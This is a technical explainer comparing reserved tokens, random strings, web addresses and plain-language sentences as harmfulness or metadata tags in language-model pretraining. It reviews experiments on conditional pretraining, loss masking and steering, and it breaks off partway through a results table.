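# Reserved tokens or plain language as harmfulness tags in language model pretraining

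## What is a harmfulness tag, and how does a model learn to use one?

A harmfulness tag is a marker that developers add to a language model's training text wherever a labeller, which can be a classifier or a person, has judged the text harmful. Some schemes also mark harmless text. The labeller is nearly always another model, because a pretraining corpus runs to billions or trillions of words. The common alternative to tagging is to delete harmful text before training, but the model then can't learn from it, for example how to recognise an insult. Tagging keeps the text. If the training works, the model can tell tagged text from the rest, and its operator can use the tag to steer its output away from harm.

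A tag can be almost anything. Developers have used a symbol reserved for the purpose, a numerical score and a plain English sentence. Researchers who wanted faster training, with safety as a side benefit, have used web addresses and even random strings. Whether the choice matters depends on what the model receives as input from a tagged document.

### Tokens, embeddings and conditional pretraining

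Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model practises predicting text. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next unit. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the unit that really came next, and an optimiser keeps adjusting the model's weights to bring the loss down. Predicting one unit at a time is enough to cover whole texts, because the probability of a text x is a product:

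p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The units are tokens, which are usually whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of letters and uses each one to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, has a vocabulary of 128,896 entries and works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The rows start out random. Training adjusts them, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar rows. A token's meaning to a model refers to what training has stored in its row and in the weights that process the row.

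Conditional pretraining changes the data and leaves this machinery alone. The developer puts a tag c in front of a text, and the model learns what text is likely given the tag:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

The method took its modern form in CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters from the software company Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, called their tags control codes and took them from structure already in the corpus, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or the name of a Reddit forum. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) puts the number of codes at around 50. Each training sequence began with the code for its domain. Given the opening words "A knife", the trained model wrote about a scream and a spider under the code Horror, and wrote a satisfied customer's rating under Reviews. For part of the corpus, the code included the page's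 web address, and the model learned enough about the structure of addresses to follow invented ones. For example, changing the year in a made-up CNN link about a US president meeting the British prime minister changed the president from Bush to Obama to Trump. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, later applied the method to harm, with one token for sentences that a scoring program rated acceptable and another for the rest.

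### One sentence under four tags

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "People from the valley are vermin", and a labeller has flagged it.

To create a reserved token, the developer adds one entry to the model's vocabulary, say number 50,001 in a model that had 50,000, and gives it a name. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses the name potentially_unsafe_content, in angle brackets. If a tagged passage begins "People from the", the model receives the number 50,001 followed by the numbers for those words. The number 50,001 appears only in tagged text.

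A random string looks just as opaque to a person, but the tokeniser treats it as ordinary text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) replaced web addresses with strings such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The tokeniser might split this one into eight or ten fragments, each a digit or a pair of letters with thousands of other uses. Only the fragments are familiar to the model, so it has to learn the combination from the documents that carry it.

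In the scheme with real addresses, the same researchers put "URL", a colon and the site's domain above the document, followed by a blank line. For the sentence about the valley, the domain might be boards.4chan.org, an imageboard known for offensive posts. The tokens in this address also appear in other text, because people write about the site in news articles and on other forums. The address records where the sentence came from, but no labeller has read the sentence to judge whether it is harmful. A polite post from the same board gets the same tag, so an address marks harm only to the extent that a text's source predicts whether it is harmful.

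A descriptive tag states the judgement in ordinary words. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored each sample for toxicity with a commercial classifier and put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post. Post:" before each sample that scored 0.5 or higher. A tag like this places seven or eight ordinary tokens before the sentence about the valley. The token for "toxic" also appears throughout the corpus, in articles about waste, debt and marriages.

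The spelling of a reserved token is only for programmers and never reaches the model. If Maini and colleagues had named their token "banana" instead of potentially_unsafe_content, the training run would have contained the same numbers in the same order and produced the same model. If a tokeniser has not reserved the string, it splits it into pieces, including "unsafe" and "content", which carry whatever the model has learned about them elsewhere.

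At the start of pretraining, the gap is smaller than this suggests, because the row for "unsafe" is as random as the row for token 50,001. The rows diverge because the model learns "unsafe" from every text that uses the word, including product recalls and building inspections, but learns the reserved token only from tagged text. If developers add a tag after pretraining, the gap is large from the first step, because the model has already learned what the ordinary words mean but has learned nothing about the new token.

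A reserved token can be given some meaning before the model trains on it, though. *MEMENTO* (2026), a method that teaches models to summarise their own reasoning block by block, adds a token to open each block and sets its initial embedding to the average of the embeddings for "block", "start", "begin", "section" and "step". A harmfulness tag could be initialised in the same way from "toxic" and "abusive". When Korbak and colleagues added their two tokens to an already pretrained model, they used the average of all the other embeddings plus a little noise, which gives a plausible starting vector with no particular meaning. The model's performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens.

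### How the tag acquires its effect

In the example about the valley, the reserved token comes before the sentence. After "People from the valley are", a model that has not yet learned the tag gives more probability to words like "friendly" or "farmers", so the loss on "vermin" is high. The optimiser then changes the weights to make "vermin" more likely in that context. Part of this change reaches the tag's embedding through attention, the mechanism by which later positions in a text draw on earlier ones. Over millions of tagged passages, the adjustments specific to single passages largely cancel out, while the shared ones accumulate until the tag alone makes hostile words more likely. Here, "binding" means this link between the tag and some property of the tagged text.

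A model learns to associate a tag with a kind of text only because doing so helps it predict what comes next. The tag helps most in the first few words, when little else shows what sort of text is coming, and hardly at all after three paragraphs of abuse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) measured the benefit of metadata on artificial languages whose structure the researchers controlled. Models trained with metadata predicted much better when it was present at test time. When it was absent, they predicted no better on average than models trained without metadata.

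The tag is itself part of the sequence, so by default the loss covers it too, and the model learns to produce tags as well as to use them. Many developers switch this off. Loss masking keeps the tag in the input and drops its positions from the sum:

full loss = −log p(c) − Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

masked loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

In code, masking the tag can be as simple as setting the target at its positions to −100, as *MEMENTO* does for its prompts. The tag's embedding still learns, because its useful updates come from predicting the text that follows. Gao and colleagues mask the address because training on it slightly hurt results in preliminary runs. That is plausible for a tag at the start of a document, because no earlier text helps predict it and the model can learn only how common each address is. *Step 3.5 Flash* opens each training example with a readable line giving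 content type, language, domain and source. It includes that line in the loss for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then masks it on the hypothesis that the model has by then learned to use it.

Masking a reserved token in the loss also means that the model will practically never write it. The token stays in the vocabulary, so the model still gives it a probability at every other position, where it is never the correct answer. Training therefore pushes that probability towards zero everywhere, but the model can still respond to the token when it appears in the text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in a scheme that combines reserved tokens with plain language. It inserts short first-person moral reflections into documents and opens each with a reserved token. The loss excludes the token but includes the reflection, so the model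 learns to write the reflection once something else has supplied the token.

A model pretrained only on tagged text performs poorly without tags. When Gao and colleagues tagged every document with its web address, the model averaged 50.3 over ten benchmarks, against 55.7 for ordinary pretraining. The average rose to 56.7 when they used untagged text for the final 10% of training, a stage called a cooldown. Others mix in untagged text throughout training. Korbak and colleagues left the tag off 1% of sentences, and Prabhumoye and colleagues left it off 10% of the toxic samples.

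### The tag as a condition and the tag as a prediction

A developer can steer a trained model by putting the tag for acceptable text at the start of the prompt and letting the model continue, which samples from p(text | tag), the probability of the text given the tag before it. The developer can also use the model to detect harmful text by computing p(tag | text), the probability that the tag follows the text.

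Steering a model by conditioning it on a tag requires a tag for the kind of text one wants. Korbak and colleagues use their token for acceptable sentences, and Prabhumoye and colleagues use the sentence "This is a non-toxic post." Maini and colleagues tag only unsafe passages, so they have no tag for wanted text to put in front of a prompt. They instead steer using the model's predictions of the unsafe tag. At each generation step, their procedure looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations after which the tag is most probable.

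For this to work, the tag has to stay in the loss and come after some of the text it describes. Maini and colleagues scatter their tags through the unsafe passage, so each one follows some harmful words and precedes others. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested the two positions separately in *Beyond URLs*, using quality scores and topics as metadata. They masked the metadata from the loss when it came before a document and kept it in the loss when it came after. A model trained to predict a two-digit quality score at the end of each document became very accurate at it, but scored about the same on general benchmarks as a model trained without metadata (46.8 against 46.7). The researchers suspect that training focused too much on predicting the score.

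With a reserved token the prediction is a single number. The model computes a probability for every vocabulary entry at every step anyway, and the developer reads off one of them. A sentence has no such entry. Its probability is a product:

p("This is a toxic post" | text) = p("This" | text) × p("is" | text, "This") × …

Suppose the model gives "This" a probability of 3% after the sentence about the valley. Most of that 3% belongs to continuations such as "This is why we left", which have nothing to do with labels. The product of the label's token probabilities therefore depends both on how likely any label is to follow and on which label it would be. If the training data used several wordings, the developer also has to add up the products for all of them. Alternatively, the developer can append "This is a" to the text and compare the probabilities of "toxic" and "non". That gives a usable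 verdict, but the model has to process the extra words for every candidate at every step.

Bayes' rule offers another route, which works for tags of any length and survives masking. Keskar and colleagues used it to ask which part of CTRL's training data a passage most resembled:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

One runs the text through the model once under each tag and compares the probabilities. If the sentence about the valley is ten times as probable under the harmful tag as under the harmless one, and 4% of the corpus is harmful, the odds that the sentence is harmful are 10 × 4/96, or a probability of about 29%. With equal prior weights, the probability is 91%. The choice of prior therefore matters, and Keskar and colleagues chose equal weights because the true proportions favoured the largest domains too heavily. They also found the ranking of sources fragile, since adding a full stop to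 "Global warming is a lie" changed it.

### Choices that comparisons tend to mix

"Reserved token or plain language" sounds like one choice and contains at least five.

The simplest difference between tags is length. CTRL's domain codes were single tokens, and *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) extended the model to accept codes of several tokens. Tags also differ in whether they have meaning, which is separate from length, since the random string is long but meaningless. A third difference is whether a user can type the tag. Anyone can type a random string or a sentence, but ordinary typed text never produces a reserved token.

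A tag's wording can be fixed or varied. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested a fixed line, "toxicity: 0.5", against instructions drawn at random from a set of three. Rallio (2023) goes further in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note for the open-data group LAION, and proposes a set of descriptive tags and a short synopsis written for each text. Rallio favors readable tags partly because auditors and users could inspect them, an advantage that would hold even if the model learned equally well from gibberish.

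The number of values a tag can take is easy to overlook. Fan and colleagues placed quality scores before documents and found that scores with three coarse levels did not speed up training, while finer scores let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match ordinary training on 100 billion. Harmfulness tags usually have one or two values, fewer than the coarsest scale in that experiment.

| Scheme | Tokens per tag | Meaning outside the tag | Typeable | Wording | Distinct values |
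|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | one | none | no | fixed | one |
| Korbak and colleagues | one | none | no | fixed | two |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, score line | several | some | yes | fixed | two |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues, instructions | several | yes | yes | varied | two |
| Gao and colleagues, real addresses | several | yes | yes | fixed for each site | very many |
| Gao and colleagues, random strings | several | almost none | yes | fixed for each site | very many |

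The reserved token used by Maini and colleagues and the instructions used by Prabhumoye and colleagues differ in every column, so if one worked better than the other, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible. The two rows from Gao and colleagues differ only in meaning.

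## Why did meaningless metadata work as well as real web addresses?

Gao and colleagues replaced every web address in their training data with a random string, and the resulting model did as well on benchmarks as the one trained with real addresses. This is the cleanest test so far of whether a tag's meaning matters in pretraining, but it is limited because the benchmark prompts contained no tags.

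### The hashed-address experiment

All the models compared had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM, a web corpus already filtered for quality. Gao and colleagues tagged every document until the cooldown, which was the last 10% of training. They evaluated the models on ten benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense, with five solved examples in each prompt.

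Hashing replaced each distinct domain name with its own fixed random string, so all Wikipedia articles still shared a tag that no other site used. Other runs gave the model either more information than the domain name or less.

| Tag before each document | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | | 55.7 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Hashed domain name | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
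| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Topic generated by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |
| Domain name if among the most common 0.2% | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain name if among the most common 2% | en.wikipedia.org, or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Last part of the domain name | org | 56.2 |

Gaining one point takes a good deal of computing with standard training, which needed 50% more tokens, 240 billion in total, to reach 56.7.

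The researchers obtained all of these scores without metadata in the prompt, so the comparison measures how training with tags affects a model that is later used without them. It doesn't measure whether a hashed tag could steer the model's output.

Gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence because each score comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues took the standard model at the 90% mark and finished its training three times on different data. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1. But the three runs shared the same starting weights and the same first 144 billion tokens, so independent runs would probably differ by more. The run with tags for the most common 2% of domain names, which cover 65% of the text, scored slightly lower than the run with tags for the most common 0.2%, which cover only 42%. This may be another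 sign of that larger variation.

The gain over standard training is better supported. Tagging with real domain names also helped at three other model sizes and on two other corpora, by between 0.2 and 1.1 points. The individual benchmark scores suggest that hashed names had the same effect, not just the same average. With real names, the ten scores rose by a total of 10.0 points, of which 8.5 came from OpenBookQA (elementary science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). With hashed names, the total was 10.3 points, of which the same two benchmarks contributed 8.5.

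An attempt to repeat the basic result had mixed success. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Tagging with addresses followed by a cooldown gave 46.7 on their nine benchmarks, the same as standard training. Mixing in 10% untagged text throughout instead raised the score to 47.8. They suggest that the different data, model and evaluation software could explain why the original recipe failed. The benefit of addresses seems real but depends on the setup. They did not test hashed addresses, so the finding that these work as well as real ones still rests on one run.

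### Why the name can be irrelevant

A model that receives no tag has to work out from the text itself what kind of document it is reading. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction is then a weighted average:

p(next word | text so far) = p(next word | text so far, Wikipedia) × p(Wikipedia | text so far) + p(next word | text so far, Reddit) × p(Reddit | text so far)

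A tag that identifies the source sets one weight to 1 and the other to 0. This calculation depends only on which documents carry which tag, so the tag's spelling doesn't matter.

The argument can be made exact. Let h be a rule that replaces each tag c with another string h(c) and never gives two tags the same string. The documents that now carry h(c) are exactly the ones that carried c, so

p(x | h(c)) = p(x | c)

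The lowest average loss that any model can reach when it sees the tag is the conditional entropy of the text given the tag:

H(X | C) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(x | c) log p(x | c)

The outer sum runs over tags and the inner one over texts. Renaming the tags doesn't change any of the probabilities, so H(X | h(C)) = H(X | C).

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that open with "People from the valley are". Half come from an encyclopedia and half from a forum, and the next word is always "farmers" or "vermin".

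| Source | "farmers" | "vermin" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Forum | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Both | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Without tags, the best possible prediction is 55% "farmers" and 45% "vermin", which gives an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If each document carries the name of its source, the best prediction for "farmers" is 90% in the encyclopedia and 20% in the forum. The average losses are then 0.33 and 0.50, or 0.41 over the whole corpus. If the encyclopedia is instead tagged "q7f" and the forum "z2k", a model that sees "q7f" should still predict "farmers" with 90% probability, and the loss over the corpus is still 0.41. Swapping the two sources' real names, so that every forum post carries the encyclopedia's name and vice versa, also leaves the loss at 0.41.

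Changing the groups, however, can change the loss. If both sources carry the tag "org", or if someone shuffles the tags at random among the documents, the tags no longer help the model and the loss returns to 0.69. In general, merging groups never lowers the lowest reachable loss and can raise it, which fits the weaker score for tags such as "org". Gao and colleagues did not train a model on shuffled addresses, which would have done the reverse of hashing by keeping the familiar names and destroying the grouping.

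By the same reasoning, a label should add nothing if the model could infer it from another label. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested a similar case by training one-billion-parameter models on English-language news tagged with each article's web address, country and continent. An address usually reveals the country, through an ending such as ".jp" or the newspaper's name. Tagging with the address alone reduced loss on new text nearly as much as using all three tags. Tagging with the country or continent alone reduced it less.

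### Where the argument stops

The derivation concerns the lowest loss a perfect learner could reach. A real model has to learn from a limited number of documents and generalise from the tags it has seen, and the tags' names can affect both.

Many tags are rare. In DCLM the most common domain name, en.wikipedia.org, covers just 0.256% of documents, and 98% of the domain names have roughly a hundred documents or fewer each. If a small newspaper's address contains the word "gazette", the model can predict news from the first article onwards, which it couldn't do from a random string. Gao and colleagues trained models with only the common names and concluded that the rare ones contribute to the gain. Yet hashing all the names, rare and common, did not hurt average performance, so the model didn't need readable names to get whatever benefit the rare ones gave. Rarity is hardly an issue for a harmfulness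 tag, which may appear on millions of documents.

Names also matter when tags share parts. Almost every document has its own full address, so hashing full addresses would give nearly every document a different random string. The renaming would still be one-to-one, and in theory the loss could fall to zero, because the string would identify the document. But a model that sees each string only once can't learn anything useful from it. Real full addresses are useful because they share domain names and familiar words. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested the parts separately. Standard training scored 46.7, the opening "https://" alone 46.6, the rest of the address after the domain name 46.9, the domain name 47.2 and the full address 47.7. The part after the domain name often works as a short summary of the page, and hashing would erase it. Gao and colleagues hashed only domain names, which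 already group documents, so their result doesn't extend to tags that are useful because of their parts.

The derivation doesn't apply to a tag that never occurred in training, because p(x | c) comes from documents that carry c. But a readable name can still have an effect. Gao and colleagues invented addresses to match their benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com. Putting these before the prompts raised the average score of the model trained on real addresses from 56.7 to 57.2. The model had presumably learned what to expect from sites with "fact" or "quiz" in their names. A new random string would give it no such clue. Readable names can't replace missing text, though. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, the model predicted that continent's articles less well, whether or not it received their metadata.

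The last exception is the most relevant to descriptive tags. In the derivation, h renames the tag everywhere it occurs, but a word like "toxic" also occurs in ordinary text, which h doesn't change. The lowest reachable loss is still the same, because the model can identify the label by its position. But what the model learns about the word elsewhere can speed up learning when the label agrees with ordinary usage, or slow it down when it doesn't. In the worked example, swapping the names of the encyclopedia and the forum doesn't raise the lowest reachable loss, and neither would putting "toxic" on all the polite documents. A real model, however, would have to learn a use of "toxic" that contradicts most of the other uses in its training text. Domain names test this effect only weakly, because they appear outside the tag far less often than everyday words do.

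### Why tagged training helps after the tags are gone

The relabelling argument explains why hashed names can match real ones, but not why either should beat standard training on prompts without tags. The model trained with domain names was no better than the standard model at predicting untagged text. Its perplexity on new documents (a measure derived from the loss, where lower is better) was 13.3, against 13.2 for the standard model. The improvement from the tags showed up in question answering but not in average prediction.

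Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses that they call preliminary, and neither requires the model to understand the tags. The model may learn which sources are useful and give them more weight, in effect adjusting the mixture of its own training data. Or the tags may help the model form more structured representations of the corpus without ranking sources by quality.

#### Giving more weight to useful sources

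The most striking support for this idea comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. In one set of experiments, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, each of which appeared 100 times in varied wording. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. The junk cut the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20, compared with a model trained on the same facts equally often without junk.

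Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token at the start of every useful biography. This reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures to each fact instead of 100, the tagged model matched the one trained for 100 exposures without junk, while an untagged model still fell short by a factor of 3. The token had no meaning before training, and the training data contained no explanation that it marked useful text. They interpret this to mean that a model can detect on its own which sources are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

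This resembles using a reserved token as a harmfulness tag, except that a harmfulness tag usually marks the unwanted text. Allen-Zhu and Li report that marking the junk also works. They doubt that this is practical, because junk on the real web comes from many sites and has no common identifier. A classifier that judges the text itself could supply one. However, they measured how well the model stored facts, and their junk was random facts in the same style as the useful ones. Abusive text is different because a model can recognise much of it without a tag.

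A fine-tuning experiment shows more directly that a random string can change how much a model learns from the text after it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about the aliases and definitions stating who each alias was. Every definition opened with one of two six-character strings, one used only for correct definitions and the other only for incorrect ones.

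In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The definitions were now correct under both strings, but the model still answered later questions about the new aliases more accurately when the definition had carried the string that used to mark correct ones. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers also tested a third string, which the model had never seen before. When they asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with the new string than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this result, which suggests that an unfamiliar tag is not always neutral.

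It is less certain that the same mechanism produced the gain in Gao and colleagues' models. If the tags helped mainly by letting the model ignore poor sources, they should help most on corpora with many poor sources. DCLM is a filtered subset of RefinedWeb, another corpus in their tests, and the gain was 1.0 points on DCLM and 0.8 on RefinedWeb. Because these are single runs, the difference doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't support it either.

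#### Forming more structured representations

Researchers can test the alternative's prediction about the model's internal state with probes, small classifiers that try to identify a property of the text from that state. Fan and colleagues trained probes to identify a document's topic, its quality and which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written it. On all three tasks, the probes did worst on the model from standard training. They did particularly well on quality and authorship when the model had been trained with full web addresses. The models received no metadata during this test, so training with the tags had changed how they represented ordinary text.

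*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found less favourable results with artificial languages. Sentences came from 32 possible grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and the metadata named some or all of those choices. When tested without metadata, models trained with it were worse at identifying the grammar from a short prompt. After five symbols, a model trained with labels for three of the five choices produced a grammatical completion 7% of the time, compared with 81% for a model trained without labels. After 25 symbols, the figures were 88% and 82%. A plausible reason is that a model that often receives labels for the grammar gets less practice at inferring it from a few symbols. Once the prompt has revealed the grammar, the model can use what it learned about that grammar from labelled sentences.

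The two sets of results are compatible, because Fan and colleagues' probes read up to 100 tokens of each document. Prompt length also mattered when Fan and colleagues tried to repeat the basic result. Web addresses produced a gain of 1.1 points when the prompt contained five solved examples, but only 0.2 points when it contained none. All the averages in the hashed-address comparison come from prompts with five examples, so its one-point gain may be largely confined to long prompts.

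A further experiment, in *Beyond URLs*, complicates the idea that grouping explains the gain. Fan and colleagues added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five before 90% of the training sequences. These tokens carry no meaning and distinguish no groups, so by the relabelling argument they can't lower the reachable loss. The average score still rose from 46.7 to 47.1, compared with 47.7 for full addresses. The model's attention to the tokens varied with document quality, and the researchers conclude that the model had learned to use them to encode the quality it inferred. Extra positions alone don't seem to be enough, since a pair of empty markers before each document produced no gain.

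If that result holds up, part of the benefit of metadata depends on neither its meaning nor how it groups documents. Gao and colleagues conclude that signals that group documents together are enough. The hashed run supports the idea that these signals don't need to be meaningful. But they did not train a model with the same random string before every document, so it is still unknown how much of the one-point gain came from grouping.

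## Does that result carry over to steering a model away from harm?

Hashed addresses sort documents into many thousands of groups, while a harmfulness tag usually sorts them into two. Having only two groups probably rules out faster training, but it needn't prevent steering. The lack of a steering test is a bigger gap. Gao and colleagues measured benchmark scores on prompts without tags, but a developer adds a harmfulness tag to change what the model writes. The published steering with web addresses doesn't fill this gap, because it relies on names that already mean something to the model.

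### How much information a yes/no tag carries

A label that applies to a share p of documents carries −log₂ p bits of information each time it appears, so rare labels carry more. Suppose a labeller flags 4% of documents. The harmful tag then carries −log₂ 0.04 = 4.64 bits, and a harmless tag, or the absence of any tag, carries −log₂ 0.96 = 0.06 bits. The average over the corpus is

H = 0.04 × 4.64 + 0.96 × 0.06 = 0.24 bits per document

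The most common domain name in DCLM covers 0.256% of documents, so it carries −log₂ 0.00256 = 8.6 bits of information, about 35 times the average for the harmfulness tag. All other domain names are rarer and therefore carry more.

On average, a tag can't reduce the total loss on a document by more than the information it carries. Gao and colleagues' standard model had a perplexity of 13.2, which is 3.7 bits per token, or 3,700 bits for a 1,000-token document. A yes/no tag could reduce that by at most 0.24 bits. A domain name could reduce it more, although some of its information may be irrelevant to the text. Tagging single sentences, as Korbak and colleagues do, also raises the limit. If the labeller flagged 4% of sentences at random, the tags in a 40-sentence document would carry 9.7 bits. They would carry less in practice because harmful sentences cluster.

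Only information that the earlier text doesn't already contain is useful to the model. Castillo and colleagues write this as

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where Y is the upcoming text, F the label and C the text so far. They argue that this quantity is what makes steering possible, because a model learns to rely on a label only as far as the label improves its predictions. If so, a harmfulness tag might have little influence once a hostile passage is under way.

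Their own method is designed to increase the quantity. It describes each stretch of about 256 tokens with a selection from 844 labels, instead of one good/bad label. The labels are derived from features found inside another language model. The method also splices documents together so that earlier text predicts later text less well. A smaller version with 2,074 labels steered better than a conventional model of similar size trained on the same data. But that version also received the labels through a separate channel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more labels.

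### Which metadata speeds up training

Two studies described earlier used the same corpus and model size to test how detailed metadata has to be. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues compared full web addresses with a three-level quality score and with topic and format labels drawn from two lists of 24 categories. Only the addresses sped up training. Because addresses are longer than the other labels, the researchers tested whether length explained the speedup by adding the other labels to the address. This lowered the average score from 47.8 to between 46.0 and 46.7.

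In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues added finer versions of the same labels. The fine quality score was a whole number from 25 to 50, and a language model wrote the fine topics and formats as free-form text. The bit limits in this table follow from the number of possible values.

| Metadata before each document | Possible values | Most it can carry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 46.7 |
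| Same five new tokens every time | 1 | 0 bits | 47.1 |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 1.6 bits | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 26 | 4.7 bits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | 576 | 9.2 bits | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | unlimited | no fixed limit | 47.3 |
| Full web address | unlimited | no fixed limit | 47.7 |

The researchers conclude that fine detail is what makes a label useful. Within each kind of label, the finer version did better, but the number of bits doesn't explain all the results in the table. The 576 combinations of topic and format could carry up to 9.2 bits, about twice as much as the fine quality score, yet they brought no gain. They carry less than that because some combinations are more common than others. The label may also add little because a reader can usually guess the topic and format from the first few lines.

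A tag can improve training without giving the operator a way to steer the model. The five constant tokens discussed earlier raised the score even though they carry no information about the document. The model's attention to them varied with a document's quality, but not with its topic or format. Because the tokens are the same in every document, the operator has no other value to switch to.

The gains also depended little on better prediction during training. Of the metadata that raised benchmark scores, only full addresses visibly made training loss fall faster. The part of the address after the domain name alone lowered the loss almost as fast, but it barely improved the benchmarks. It probably lowered the loss because it often contains words that the model can copy into its predictions.

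A yes/no harmfulness tag is coarser than any label that sped up training in these studies, so a developer shouldn't expect it to make training more efficient. The one counterexample is the experiment with artificial biographies described earlier, where a single token marking useful text recovered most of the capacity lost to junk. But the two groups of text in that experiment differed far more in usefulness than harmful and harmless web pages are likely to.

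### Why a coarse tag can still steer

Steering needs much less information than faster training does. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | tag) = p(tag | x) × p(x) / p(tag)

Suppose again that the harmless tag covers 96% of documents, and that the labeller always gives the same text the same tag. Under the harmless tag, a harmless text is about 1.04 times (1/0.96) as probable as without a tag, and a text the labeller would flag has zero probability. A perfect learner would therefore never write flagged text under this tag, even though the tag carries only 0.06 bits of information.

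Real models learn imperfectly, and they may learn the harmful tag more firmly than the harmless one because it offers a larger saving. That would be a drawback for a developer who wants to put the harmless tag in the prompt. Learning what the harmless tag rules out saves at most 0.06 bits per harmless document, while learning the harmful tag can save 4.64 bits per harmful document. Harmful documents are rare, but the harmful tag still accounts for about three quarters of the total possible saving.

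*URLs Help, Topics Guide* supports the view that steering a model and speeding up its training are separate effects. Fan and colleagues gave each model a label that suited the benchmark. A fitting URL raised the average score from 47.8 to 48.3, and the label "Quality Score: 5" raised it from 46.6 to 47.0. The topic and format labels, which had not sped up training, produced the largest gain, from 46.7 to 47.5.

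They also amplified the effect of a label with a method called classifier-free guidance. The model computes a score for each candidate token twice, with the label and without it, and the procedure combines the two:

guided score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ to 0 removes the label's effect, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect, and negative values push the text away from what the label stands for. In the earlier example about people from the valley, "vermin" had a probability of 45% without a tag and 10% under the encyclopedia's tag. Setting γ to 1.5 with the encyclopedia's tag lowers the probability to 4%. If the developer has only the forum's tag, under which "vermin" has a probability of 80%, setting γ to −1 lowers the probability to 14%. So guidance could use a tag that marks only harmful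 text, and it works the same way whether or not the tag is readable.

Strong guidance can make the output worse, though. With a label for a fashion blog and γ = 2, the model continued "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" with "of his taste in makeup". At γ = −2, it wrote that he had killed too many people and become too dangerous. These experiments show that coarse labels can steer a model, but they measured benchmark accuracy and the quality of continuations, not whether the labels reduce harm.

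### Steering with real and invented addresses

Gao and colleagues measured both toxicity and the effect of addresses on benchmark scores. They chose the invented addresses described earlier without trial and error, to avoid fitting them to the tests. These addresses raised the tagged model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while the standard model's barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8.

That contrast suggests that tagged training taught the model to use addresses, but the results on individual benchmarks are less clear. On two of them, the invented address helped the standard model about as much as the tagged one. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it added 1.4 points to the tagged model's score and 1.3 to the standard model's. On TruthfulQA, the gains were 1.6 points for the tagged model and 1.9 for the standard one.

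The effect was larger when the prompt contained no solved examples. The researchers compared a real trivia site with 4chan's message boards, using the tagged model:

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

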